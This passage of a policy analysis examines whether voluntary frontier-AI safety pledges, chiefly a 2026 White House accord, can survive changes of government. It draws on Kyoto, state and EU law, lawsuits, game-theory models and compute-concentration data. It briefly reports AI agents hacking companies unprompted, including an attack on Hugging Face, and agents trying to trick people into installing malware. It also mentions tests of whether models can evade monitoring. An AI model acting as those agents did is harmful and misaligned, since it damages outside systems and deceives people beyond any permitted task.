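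Even an accredited auditor might not satisfy everyone. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some outside evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety research. A company's critics may distrust an auditor they consider too close to the company, and White House officials may distrust another for its politics. Without an agreed standard, a new administration could reject every auditor that the previous one accepted.

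### What both parties have asked for

All of the six companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 pledges. Both documents cover monitoring dangerous abilities, outside scrutiny and sharing good practice. The 2026 accord adds the board committee and the internal checking team, and explicitly addresses models that hack systems unprompted. But its four commitments leave out several of the earlier promises, including public reports on new models, watermarks, rewards for people who find flaws, and research on discrimination and privacy.

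In 2023 the companies promised to let outsiders attack their models, while in 2026 they promised to let an auditor assess whether their controls work. That assessment could include attacking the models, but it could also mean reviewing paperwork. The auditor reports to the board, and the four commitments don't require a company to publish the findings.

Biden and Trump have both asked frontier developers for internal safeguards and outside checks. Trump's officials also renewed the federal testing agreements and, in August 2026, got leading developers to accept a voluntary government review of their models, as Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports. Kyoto never had this much bipartisan support, since no Republican president ever asked for anything like it.

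This agreement between presidents has limits. Trump arrived at pledges similar to Biden's, rather than adopting them, after a series of hacking incidents and five weeks before the midterm elections. On the day he signed, he also promised never to "stifle" the technology. The political pressure was real, though, and a president of either party would have reason to want such a promise. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), in The Straits Times, cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that September in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow development.

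The accord also resulted partly from personal relationships that a successor would not inherit. The Straits Times reported that Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. A Democratic president might keep the audits and board committees but would be unlikely to want Trump's name on them.

The voluntary programmes that Clinton and Bush ran for industry are the better climate precedent here, and they had little or no measurable effect on emissions. Support from both parties kept the government asking for pledges but did not make those pledges demanding, and the same could happen with AI.

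### Congress before and after the midterms

Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill to create an AI safety board on the day Trump signed the accord. Trump said he might set up his own ten-person board to watch over AI safety. A new president in 2029 could abolish that advisory board without Congress, but not one created by statute.

That day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had made an earlier House report on AI legislation obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". According to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation and Congress is at an impasse.

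The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November, and the new Congress meets in January 2027. A party that controls even one chamber can hold hearings, summon executives and refuse to pass bills it dislikes, including a spending bill with a rider like Knollenberg's. It cannot enact an AI safety law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump could veto any that passed. Until 2029, the new Congress is therefore better placed to protect existing state laws than to replace the accord with a federal law.

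### Who could remove each support

| Support | Who could remove or weaken it | Could a new president do so alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 accord | The president or any signatory | Yes, by ignoring it |
| State AI laws | The state's legislature, Congress or the courts | No |
| The EU AI Act | The European Parliament and member governments | No |
| The EU code of practice | The European Commission or any signatory | No |
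| Customers' contracts | The parties to the contract | Only for federal contracts |
| Securities law and lawsuits | Congress, state legislatures or the courts | No, but the president's appointees can stop federal enforcement |

### Three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day before the accord. The law took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any significant change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of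 up to $1 million per violation.

The duty to follow the framework is the most important one for voluntary pledges, because it lets a state enforce a company's own published promises. California's SB 53 also requires each framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, which Biden had asked companies to protect in 2023. Companies did worst on that pledge, and the 2026 accord does not mention it.

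Enforcing companies' own promises can also encourage them to promise less. A developer that expects fines for breaking its framework has a reason to write a cautious one and make its more ambitious promises outside it. Anthropic already keeps its voluntary policy separate from its compliance document, and it dropped the pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing does not prove a connection, and Anthropic gave other reasons.

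From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had passed much higher fines and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated milder terms. The Paypers reported that New York was already registering developers in November 2026.

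Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audit requirement is the closest legal replacement for the accord's third commitment, and it starts before the next presidential inauguration. Illinois could therefore object if a developer dismissed its auditor in 2029, even if the White House did not.

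These laws also have weaknesses. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million line, and much less for a large one. A threshold based on computing power can become outdated if developers learn to train dangerous models with less of it. None of the laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop, so no legal requirement replaces the promise to pause, which the leading companies have weakened.

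The sponsors of the three laws still regard the matter as open. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published on 3 September, they said that recent reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software were a warning shot.

### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override a state law with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal money from states that passed them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would have to persuade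 a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute.

The attempt to legislate continued in 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, warns that a federal framework could displace state laws at once, but officials would need years to develop testing methods and certify assessors. In the meantime, developers might face neither state nor federal duties.

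As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing the three state acts. The outgoing Congress could still attach one to a larger bill before January. After that, supporters will need Democratic votes, and Trahan's involvement suggests that some Democrats would consider national rules if they were strong enough. A federal law that copied California's duties and added Illinois's audits might outlast several presidents, but one that displaced the state laws and referred companies to the accord would leave the safeguards dependent on the White House.

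Drafters of a federal law would have some agreement to build on. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU AI Act and companies' own frameworks, finds an emerging consensus on the broad outline but disagreement over definitions and scope. It warns that such details have often obstructed legislation.

### European law

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is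 higher.

A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the act binds companies whether or not they sign. This makes the code stronger than the White House accord, because a company that leaves it still has to satisfy the European Commission in some other way.

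No American president can repeal the act, though one could threaten tariffs to get it weakened. The Commission has already shown some willingness to retreat by proposing in November 2025 to delay the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, but not its main duties for general-purpose models. A developer could also keep a model out of Europe, but it would lose a large market. The act would do little about a dangerous model that an American company used only internally or sold only in the United States.

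### Lawsuits, prospectuses and contracts

Companies also risk lawsuits if their safeguards fail. OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on a California law against computer fraud and cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. The Los Angeles Times reported that California also sued OpenAI over the attack in November, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

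The accord might help such plaintiffs, because a court in a negligence case can treat common industry practice as evidence of what a careful company would do. If six leading developers have external auditors and a seventh does not, the seventh's lawyers will have to explain why. A signatory that abandoned its audits after 2029 would also have to explain why it stopped, whether or not the new president cared about the accord.

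Selling shares creates a further obligation. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Federal securities law lets investors sue over false statements that matter to a company's value, but courts usually dismiss claims about vague promises. A promise of "robust internal controls" might be too vague to sue over, but a court could easily check a statement that an independent auditor had examined a model. The December deadlines may therefore make the accord more useful in court, provided companies repeat the specific commitments to investors.

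Private investors can bring these cases even if the president's appointees at the Securities and Exchange Commission do not. The Federal Trade Commission can also treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but whether it does depends on the administration's priorities. Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would pursue misuse of AI. Customers such as hospital groups and banks could require audits in their contracts. Those requirements would last until the contracts ended, while a new administration could drop the same requirement from future federal purchases.

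### What states did after Kyoto

State climate laws filled part of the gap that Bush left when he abandoned Kyoto. In 2002 California passed a law to limit greenhouse gases from cars, and in 2006 it passed another to return the state's emissions to their 1990 level by 2020. It reached that level four years early, partly because of the recession and cheaper clean energy. Several north-eastern states agreed in 2005 to cap emissions from power stations and trade permits, and their programme began in 2009. Massachusetts and other states sued the federal government, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in their case that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, contradicting Bush's letter to the four senators.

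Not all state laws were secure. New Jersey left the power station programme under a Republican governor in 2011 and rejoined under a Democrat in 2020. California's car rules needed federal permission because the Clean Air Act generally pre-empts state emission standards for new vehicles. The Bush administration refused permission in 2007, the Obama administration granted it in 2009, and in 2025 Trump and Congress revoked the permissions behind several later rules. The 2006 law needed no such permission and remained in force throughout. California's AI law currently needs none either, so federal pre-emption threatens it more than a change of president does.

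## Formal models: promises under changing governments and among few players

State laws and a president's goodwill both give a company reasons to keep a promise. Economists and political scientists use formal models to work out what happens when one of those reasons disappears. They specify mathematically what each player wants and can do, then derive the choices that follow. A model shows which assumptions a conclusion depends on, but it cannot prove that real governments or companies behave as modeled.

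### A treaty that only one party would keep

*The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2020) explains why an incumbent who wants to win the next election may avoid negotiating penalties strong enough to bind a successor, even if the incumbent fears the successor will be hostile.

In their model, a government negotiates a treaty that requires its country to cut pollution and sets a penalty s for failing to. Voters then choose between a "green" and a "brown" party, and the winner decides whether to comply. Compliance costs the green party c₁, the median voter (whose vote decides the election) c₂, and the brown party c₃, where c₁ < c₂ < c₃. A party complies if s is at least as large as its cost.

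- If s is below c₁, neither party complies, and the treaty is ineffective.
- If s is between c₁ and c₃, only the green party complies, and the treaty is weak.
- If s is above c₃, both parties comply, and the treaty is strong.

Neither an ineffective treaty nor a strong one wins the incumbent votes, because both parties would do the same thing after the election. Under a weak treaty, the median voter bears c₂ if the greens win and s if the browns win. If incumbents normally have an even chance of re-election, a weak treaty changes a green incumbent's chance to ½ + d(s − c₂), where d measures how strongly the treaty influences votes.

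Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three costs are 2, 5 and 8 and that d is 0.05. A green incumbent who sets the penalty at 8 has a 65 per cent chance of re-election, because voters expect the browns to break the treaty and incur a penalty worse than complying. At exactly 8 the browns are indifferent, and in the model they break the treaty. If the penalty were 9, both parties would comply and the incumbent's chance would fall to 50 per cent. A brown incumbent does best with a penalty of 2, which is just enough to make the greens comply, and can then campaign on ignoring the treaty.

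If holding office is valuable enough, both kinds of incumbent therefore sign a weak treaty, even when a strong treaty or none would serve the two countries better. Both kinds also promise larger cuts than they otherwise would, to make up for the chance that the country will not fully deliver them. Battaglini and Harstad call this "overshooting".

Their statistical evidence is suggestive at most. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) found that democracies were more likely than other states to sign 31 environmental agreements. They also studied carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries after seven air pollution treaties. In a simple comparison, treaties did more to cut emissions in democracies, which contradicts the theory. The result reversed when they controlled for fixed differences between countries.

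### Whether Kyoto fits

Battaglini and Harstad treat Kyoto as an example of their theory. They report that the American delegation aimed for 1990 emissions levels until Gore took charge and pushed it to accept a 7 per cent cut. An official who took part said Gore was planning to run for president in 2000 and expected climate policy to win votes. On this account, he wanted a treaty that only a Democratic president would ratify.

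The working paper places the Byrd–Hagel resolution after the 7 per cent target, but the Senate had passed it more than four months earlier. The correct order slightly supports the theory, because it means the White House accepted a tougher target knowing that the Senate opposed the terms, a choice that would be odd if it expected that Senate to ratify the treaty.

Other facts fit the model less well. The accounting rules made the 7 per cent target easier to meet than it looked, so any overshooting was smaller than the headline figures suggest. In the model, a green incumbent sets the highest penalty that the browns would still defy, but Kyoto imposed almost no penalty on a country that signed and never ratified. The model also has no Senate, so the country complies if the greens win, whereas a President Gore would still have needed 67 votes to ratify the treaty.

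Canada is a better match. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government ratified Kyoto and promised a 6 per cent cut without trying to build domestic support. Stephen Harper's Conservatives took office in 2006 and disregarded the target, and Canada gave notice of withdrawal in 2011. In Australia, power changed hands in the opposite direction. John Howard's conservative government negotiated a target that allowed emissions to rise by 8 per cent and signed the protocol but did not ratify it, and a Labor government did so in 2007.

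However, elections may not always lead to overshooting. In a related model from Spycher's *Elections and Political Polarisation* (2024), a green incumbent often has to moderate its ambitions to stay in office. Battaglini and Harstad's account would also be weaker if incumbents facing close elections regularly signed treaties with penalties that bound both parties.

The electoral motive looks weaker for AI. In the formula, a green incumbent's advantage from a weak treaty is at most d(c₃ − c₂), which shrinks towards zero as the brown party's costs approach the median voter's. Biden and Trump asked developers for similar safeguards, so neither could gain many votes from a pledge that only his own party would uphold. Zuckerberg's reported role in drafting the 2026 accord is a simpler explanation for its lack of penalties than the electoral motive is.

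### Terms that a successor would accept

A negotiator who cannot bind the next government can still choose terms that the next government would be willing to keep. Melnick and Smith (2023), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, study a foreign power that seeks concessions from a country whose leader may soon lose office. In the simplest version of their model, a leader gains θ from an agreement and loses x² from conceding x, so the agreement is worth keeping if θ ≥ x².

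In an example from a 2022 draft by Melnick and Smith, a dovish leader will accept a loss of up to ½ to keep an agreement with a foreign power, and a hawkish leader will accept up to ¼. A concession of ⅓ means a loss of 0.11, so both would keep the agreement. A concession of ⅔ means a loss of 0.44, which only the dove would accept, so a newly elected hawk could credibly threaten to leave and negotiate the concession down to nothing. If the hawk is likely to win the election, the foreign power often does better by asking for the smaller concession at the start.

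The 1992 climate convention, which required little of the United States, fit this pattern until Trump gave notice of leaving it. But an agreement that survives because it requires little may not achieve much.

*Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018) models a foreign government that offers payments or other concessions in return for cooperation. If an election is close, the foreign government may reach an agreement with a friendly incumbent even when the immediate costs to the two governments exceed the benefits, because generous terms help the friendly party win. A hostile incumbent signs only if there is an immediate joint gain and the election is not too close.

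Burleigh signed Kyoto for the Clinton administration nine days after the 1998 midterm elections and almost two years before the next presidential election, so the signing does not look hurried through before a vote. Buisseret and Bernhardt mention Bush's withdrawal as an example of a government's power to walk away. But in their model, a hostile successor uses that power to get better terms whenever both sides can still gain from a deal, and Bush did not ask for better terms. He may have believed that no acceptable bargain existed, or he may have gained politically from the rejection itself, a benefit the model leaves out.

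Both models also assume that a leader either carries out an agreement or ends it. Trump has neither withdrawn the US signature from the Council of Europe's AI convention nor acted on it. Researchers could test the main prediction by comparing what happens to modest and demanding agreements after a hostile government takes over. If the demanding ones lasted just as long, and governments went on complying with them, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

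### Why three can cooperate and ten struggle

Whether a party keeps its promise also depends on what the other parties do. No outside authority can force a state to keep a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore models an agreement as lasting only if no member would gain by leaving, and as growing until no outsider would gain by joining.

Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a study for the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, explains the result with a simple case. Each of N identical countries receives

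wQ − aq²/2

where q is its own pollution cut, Q is the total cut by all countries, w is the benefit to each country of one unit of Q, and a determines how quickly costs rise. A country acting alone considers only its own benefit and cuts w/a. Each of n treaty members also counts the benefit to the other members and cuts n times as much. If one leaves, the rest cut less, and this is the only punishment for leaving. It is strong enough to hold together three countries at most.

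With ten countries, w = 10 and a = 0.25, each country gets 3,800 if none cooperate and 20,000 if all do. With a treaty of three, members get 4,600 and outsiders 6,200. A country that joined as a fourth member would get only 5,600, so no fourth country joins. The treaty produces about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. The same formula gives very different results for other numbers of countries.

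| Countries | Share of the possible gain that a stable treaty delivers |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 3% |

The limit of three is specific to this formula. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, every country might join, but Barrett found that many join only when cooperation would add little benefit.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer attracted wide membership and achieved a great deal, which appears to contradict this pessimism. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, credits its threat of trade restrictions against non-members, which the basic model lacks. He criticises Kyoto's negotiators for focusing on emission limits before asking what kind of agreement they could enforce. A demanding treaty that kept many members for decades without such a threat would be much stronger evidence against his view.

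Barrett's result seems encouraging for frontier AI because only a few companies develop it. If an AI disaster would harm everyone, each company's precautions benefit the others, much as one country's pollution cuts benefit other countries. But in Barrett's model, a country that stays out of the treaty gains only the benefits of other countries' efforts, while an AI developer that skips safety tests can also take customers from its more careful competitors. This gives those competitors a further reason to skip tests themselves.

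### Racing for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the first team to build a very powerful AI system matters. Each of n teams has a random level of ability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level.

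A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how able any team is, including itself. If it reduces safety slightly, it becomes more likely to win, and this matters more when enmity is high. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added danger for no benefit. The two effects balance when safety equals μ/(e·n), so

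risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(e·n)

if μ is less than e·n. Otherwise teams take full precautions. The table shows the risk when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | 67% | 83% |

Merging four teams into two removes the risk if enmity stays at 0.5, but the risk is still 50 per cent if the two remaining teams are bitter rivals with an enmity of 1. Having few developers is therefore reassuring only if they can tolerate one another's success, which may be hardest when they belong to rival states.

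Knowing more about ability can also increase the danger. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own ability. The model covers information about ability, not about precautions, so this result is not an argument against publishing safety tests. But the 2023 pledges asked companies to report on both ability and precautions.

The assumption of a single, final winner fits AI badly so far. Developers release new models every few months, several share the market, and a company that comes third can still cause harm. It would count against the model if developers did not cut precautions when rivals were close behind and a small lead was very valuable. The high grades of leading developers in the 2026 AI Safety Index don't show whether the model is right, because it also predicts that the ablest teams will be the most careful when teams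 know only their own ability. Those teams can slow down with the least risk of losing the race.

### Pledges backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether pledges could make such a race safer. In its model, pairs of developers compete for a large prize. Skipping precautions saves a developer money and multiplies its speed by v, but brings a probability r of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Developers tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

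When the race is short and the prize large, developers would be better off if all were careful but tend to be reckless if

1 − 1/v < r < 1 − 1/(3v)

If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this range runs from about 33 to 78 per cent. Above it, developers learn to be careful without rules. Below it, they are better off collectively if they take the risk, so a penalty on all risk-taking would hold back useful work.

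This last conclusion depends on the questionable assumption that the reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed. The 2023 pledges were largely about dangers to other people, such as weapons and break-ins. Counting those victims would narrow the range in which recklessness is socially desirable.

Han and colleagues then let developers promise, before the race, to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it loses speed as a penalty, which either the other developer or an outside institution imposes. The penalty is meant to deter the developers that make the promise in order to exploit careful partners. A developer that refuses to promise can take risks without punishment. This arrangement makes developers much more careful than punishment alone does where caution is needed, and leaves them free to take risks where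 it is not.

In this model, joining is voluntary, but breaking the promise carries a penalty. The 2023 pledges and the 2026 accord have no comparable penalty, so the result does not support them as they stand. California's SB 53 is closer to the model because the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, although the developer must publish one.

The penalty also works only if someone notices the breach, which is difficult when a pledge concerns matters such as the security of model weights. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which reviews this line of research, acknowledges that the models treat developers as either safe or unsafe. A company that shortens its tests from thirty days to nine fits neither description. If pledges without penalties turned out to last as well as similar pledges with them,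 the theory's main practical lesson would no longer hold.

### When one company keeps its pledge

A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, combines the effects of governments and competitors. A company keeps a pledge if

g + m ≥ k

where g is what the government's goodwill is worth to it, m is the value it gets from satisfying customers, courts and staff, and k is the cost of keeping the pledge. All the numbers below are invented.

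| What happens | g | m | k | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president supports the pledge | 4 | 5 | 8 | Kept |
| A new president doesn't care | 0 | 5 | 8 | Dropped |
| A state law adds penalties for breaking it | 0 | 8 | 8 | Kept, with nothing to spare |
| A rival drops the same pledge | 0 | 8 | 10 | Dropped |

In the last row, k rises because the rival can now release models sooner and win customers while the company is still testing. The company could truthfully blame its rival for breaking the pledge. But if the first president were still in office and the state law still in force, g + m would be 12 and the pledge would survive. A change of government can therefore contribute to a broken promise that everyone attributes to competition.

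In this example, a law's effect also depends on whom it covers. If the state law made the rival keep its pledge too, k would stay at 8. A law covering only the first company would have to raise m to 10 to have the same effect.

The rule is too simple in several ways. The desire for government goodwill can weigh against keeping a pledge, as it did when the White House wanted to review American models before the British institute tested them. The three quantities also affect one another. When a rival drops its audits, for example, a court may find it harder to call audits standard practice, so m falls while k rises.

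Nobody can observe g, m or k directly, so the rule could explain any decision after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to estimate in advance how much each company depends on federal contracts and permits, then check whether the most dependent companies changed their conduct most after an election. If companies with little federal business dropped the same pledges at the same time, g would be a poor explanation. If a company kept a costly pledge after every outside reward had gone, the formula would probably be missing a term for its managers' own convictions.

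## Measurements of compute and market concentration: where the Kyoto comparison fails

Most formal models assume that all players are the same size, but losing certain members can leave a real agreement with little to govern, while losing others does little harm. Kyoto went ahead without the United States, then the largest emitter, but an AI agreement without the United States would cover far less of the activity it was meant to govern.

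### The 55 per cent rule

Under Article 25, quoted in the United Nations treaty record, Kyoto needed ratification by 55 parties to the climate convention to take effect. These had to include industrialised countries with 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. According to the table published with the official text, UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, the United States accounted for 36.1 per cent of those emissions and Russia for 17.4 per cent.

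- Without the United States: 100 − 36.1 = 63.9 per cent
- Without the United States and Russia: 63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5 per cent

The United States could not stop the protocol alone, but its withdrawal gave Russia a veto. Russia had little reason to use it. Its target only required it to keep emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen by about a third since Soviet industry collapsed, so it could comply easily and sell its spare allowance. Still, it did not ratify until after the European Union had agreed, in May 2004, to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. That November, its ambassador handed the ratification to Kofi Annan in Nairobi, according to UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact*. The protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

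### What Kyoto achieved in Europe

The fifteen countries that then made up the EU had jointly promised to cut their emissions by 8 per cent. From 2008 to 2012 their emissions averaged about 12 per cent below the 1990 level. Niklas Hoehne of the NewClimate Institute, a German think tank, told The National that without Kyoto the EU would have had no emissions trading, no system for sharing cuts among its members and no car standards.

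Emissions trading started poorly because governments handed out too many permits and the price crashed, but regulators later tightened the cap. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* reports that emissions covered by the scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent.

Edgar Hertwich, an industrial ecologist, told The National that it was unclear how much of Europe's progress Kyoto had caused, and the American figures support his doubt. Between 2005 and 2021, the EU's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 27 per cent and those of the United States by 18 per cent, although only the EU had a Kyoto target. The nine-point gap does not measure Kyoto's effect, since cheap shale gas helped cut emissions in the United States but not in Europe. Over the same years, China's emissions grew by 5.59 billion tonnes, nearly five times as much as Europe's fell. In the Byrd–Hagel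 resolution of 1997, the Senate had objected to China's exemption.

Other governments could still go ahead without the United States because emission cuts add up, whoever makes them. European governments also had legal power over the power stations and factories they needed to regulate. The American withdrawal made compliance cheaper for them, since the largest likely buyer of emission credits had left the market.

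### The same sum for AI

AI developers need compute, or processing power, to train and run models. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch can make this estimate because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips.

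| | Kyoto: share of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide | AI: share of world compute added since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% | 72% |
| Second largest | 17.4% (Russia) | About 10% (China) |
| Everyone except the United States | 63.9% | 28% |
| Everyone except the two largest | 46.5% | About 18% |

If an AI treaty applied Kyoto's 55 per cent rule to compute, it could not enter into force without the United States, even if every other country ratified it. The contrast is greater than the table shows, because Kyoto's percentages leave out developing countries. With them included, the United States produced less than a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide in 1990.

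The United States' share of compute is also growing. The country took 78 per cent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch's data.

Estimates of the American lead over China vary with what people count. The bank MUFG's slide *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the American share at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The writer Dan Wang gives seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) gives nine to one. Even at the lowest of these ratios, an agreement without the United States would be very incomplete. The same slide gives the EU less than 5 per cent. The EU was in a much stronger position when it rescued Kyoto, with about 24 per cent of the emissions that counted towards the 55 per cent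 rule.

Other governments do have some leverage over chip production. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes and packages them. Dutch machines print the circuits, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* describes control as split across five jurisdictions, none of which can replace another. In theory, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply companies that broke an AI agreement.

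Taiwan and South Korea are unlikely to try this against the United States, since they depend on it for their defence. Having a factory on its territory also doesn't give a government full control of it, as Liu and Turobov (2026) point out in *AI supply chain country report*. A coalition without the United States would do better to regulate what companies sell, as the EU AI Act already does.

### A pact among five companies

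A treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, whereas the chief executives of five AI developers could agree on a pact quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the largest frontier developers were using in December 2025. Its estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the combined speed of a developer's chips.

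| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The ranges are wide because Epoch has to infer most of these figures from power capacity, financial filings and analysts' estimates. The order of the top two could easily be wrong.

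The owners of the chips are a different group. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, neither of which signed the 2026 accord. These suppliers could write safety conditions into their rental contracts, so that a developer that broke its pledge would risk losing access to its computers. But none of them is a neutral enforcer, because they earn a great deal from the developers, and Google competes with Anthropic while renting chips to it.

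OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a pact of this kind in November 2026. Under the plan, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each developer would adopt "common limits" and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training.

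Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't reflect anything a model learns in the later stage, reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Kaplan would test what finished models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and would track how much of a company's research its AI systems carry out.

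Neither proposal needs Senate approval, but both could face challenges under American antitrust law. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk prosecution and private lawsuits. A hostile Justice Department could call a joint pause collusion, much as Republican state officials did with the banks' climate alliance. Having each company adopt the limits separately, as Pachocki suggests, might reduce that risk without removing it.

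### How concentration cuts both ways

With so few developers, each can watch the others closely, and a government can talk to all of them at once. But a single defection can do more damage than it could under Kyoto. European emissions cuts were still useful without US participation. If four AI developers test their models carefully and a fifth releases one that helps someone build a biological weapon, the other four's testing does not undo the harm. The race models also suggest that one defection could tempt the others to follow.

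Because there are few AI developers, there are also few targets for political pressure. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) recounts how an American export-control order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, until 1 July. No president could have shut down a comparable share of the American coal industry with one order. A president who can suspend a developer's main product can probably also persuade it privately to give up a pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed, at the White House's request, to withhold new models from the British testing institute.

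Concentration among AI developers makes a pact easier to start, but it also makes the pact's survival depend more on one government's attitude. Dozens of governments remained in Kyoto without the United States, and no single election could change them all.

### Export rules and Chinese models

American control of compute rests partly on export rules that the executive branch can change without a vote in Congress, and it has changed them repeatedly. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In 2026, according to WireScreen, the US government began to allow sales of some leading chips in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened the controls again. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison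 Foerster.

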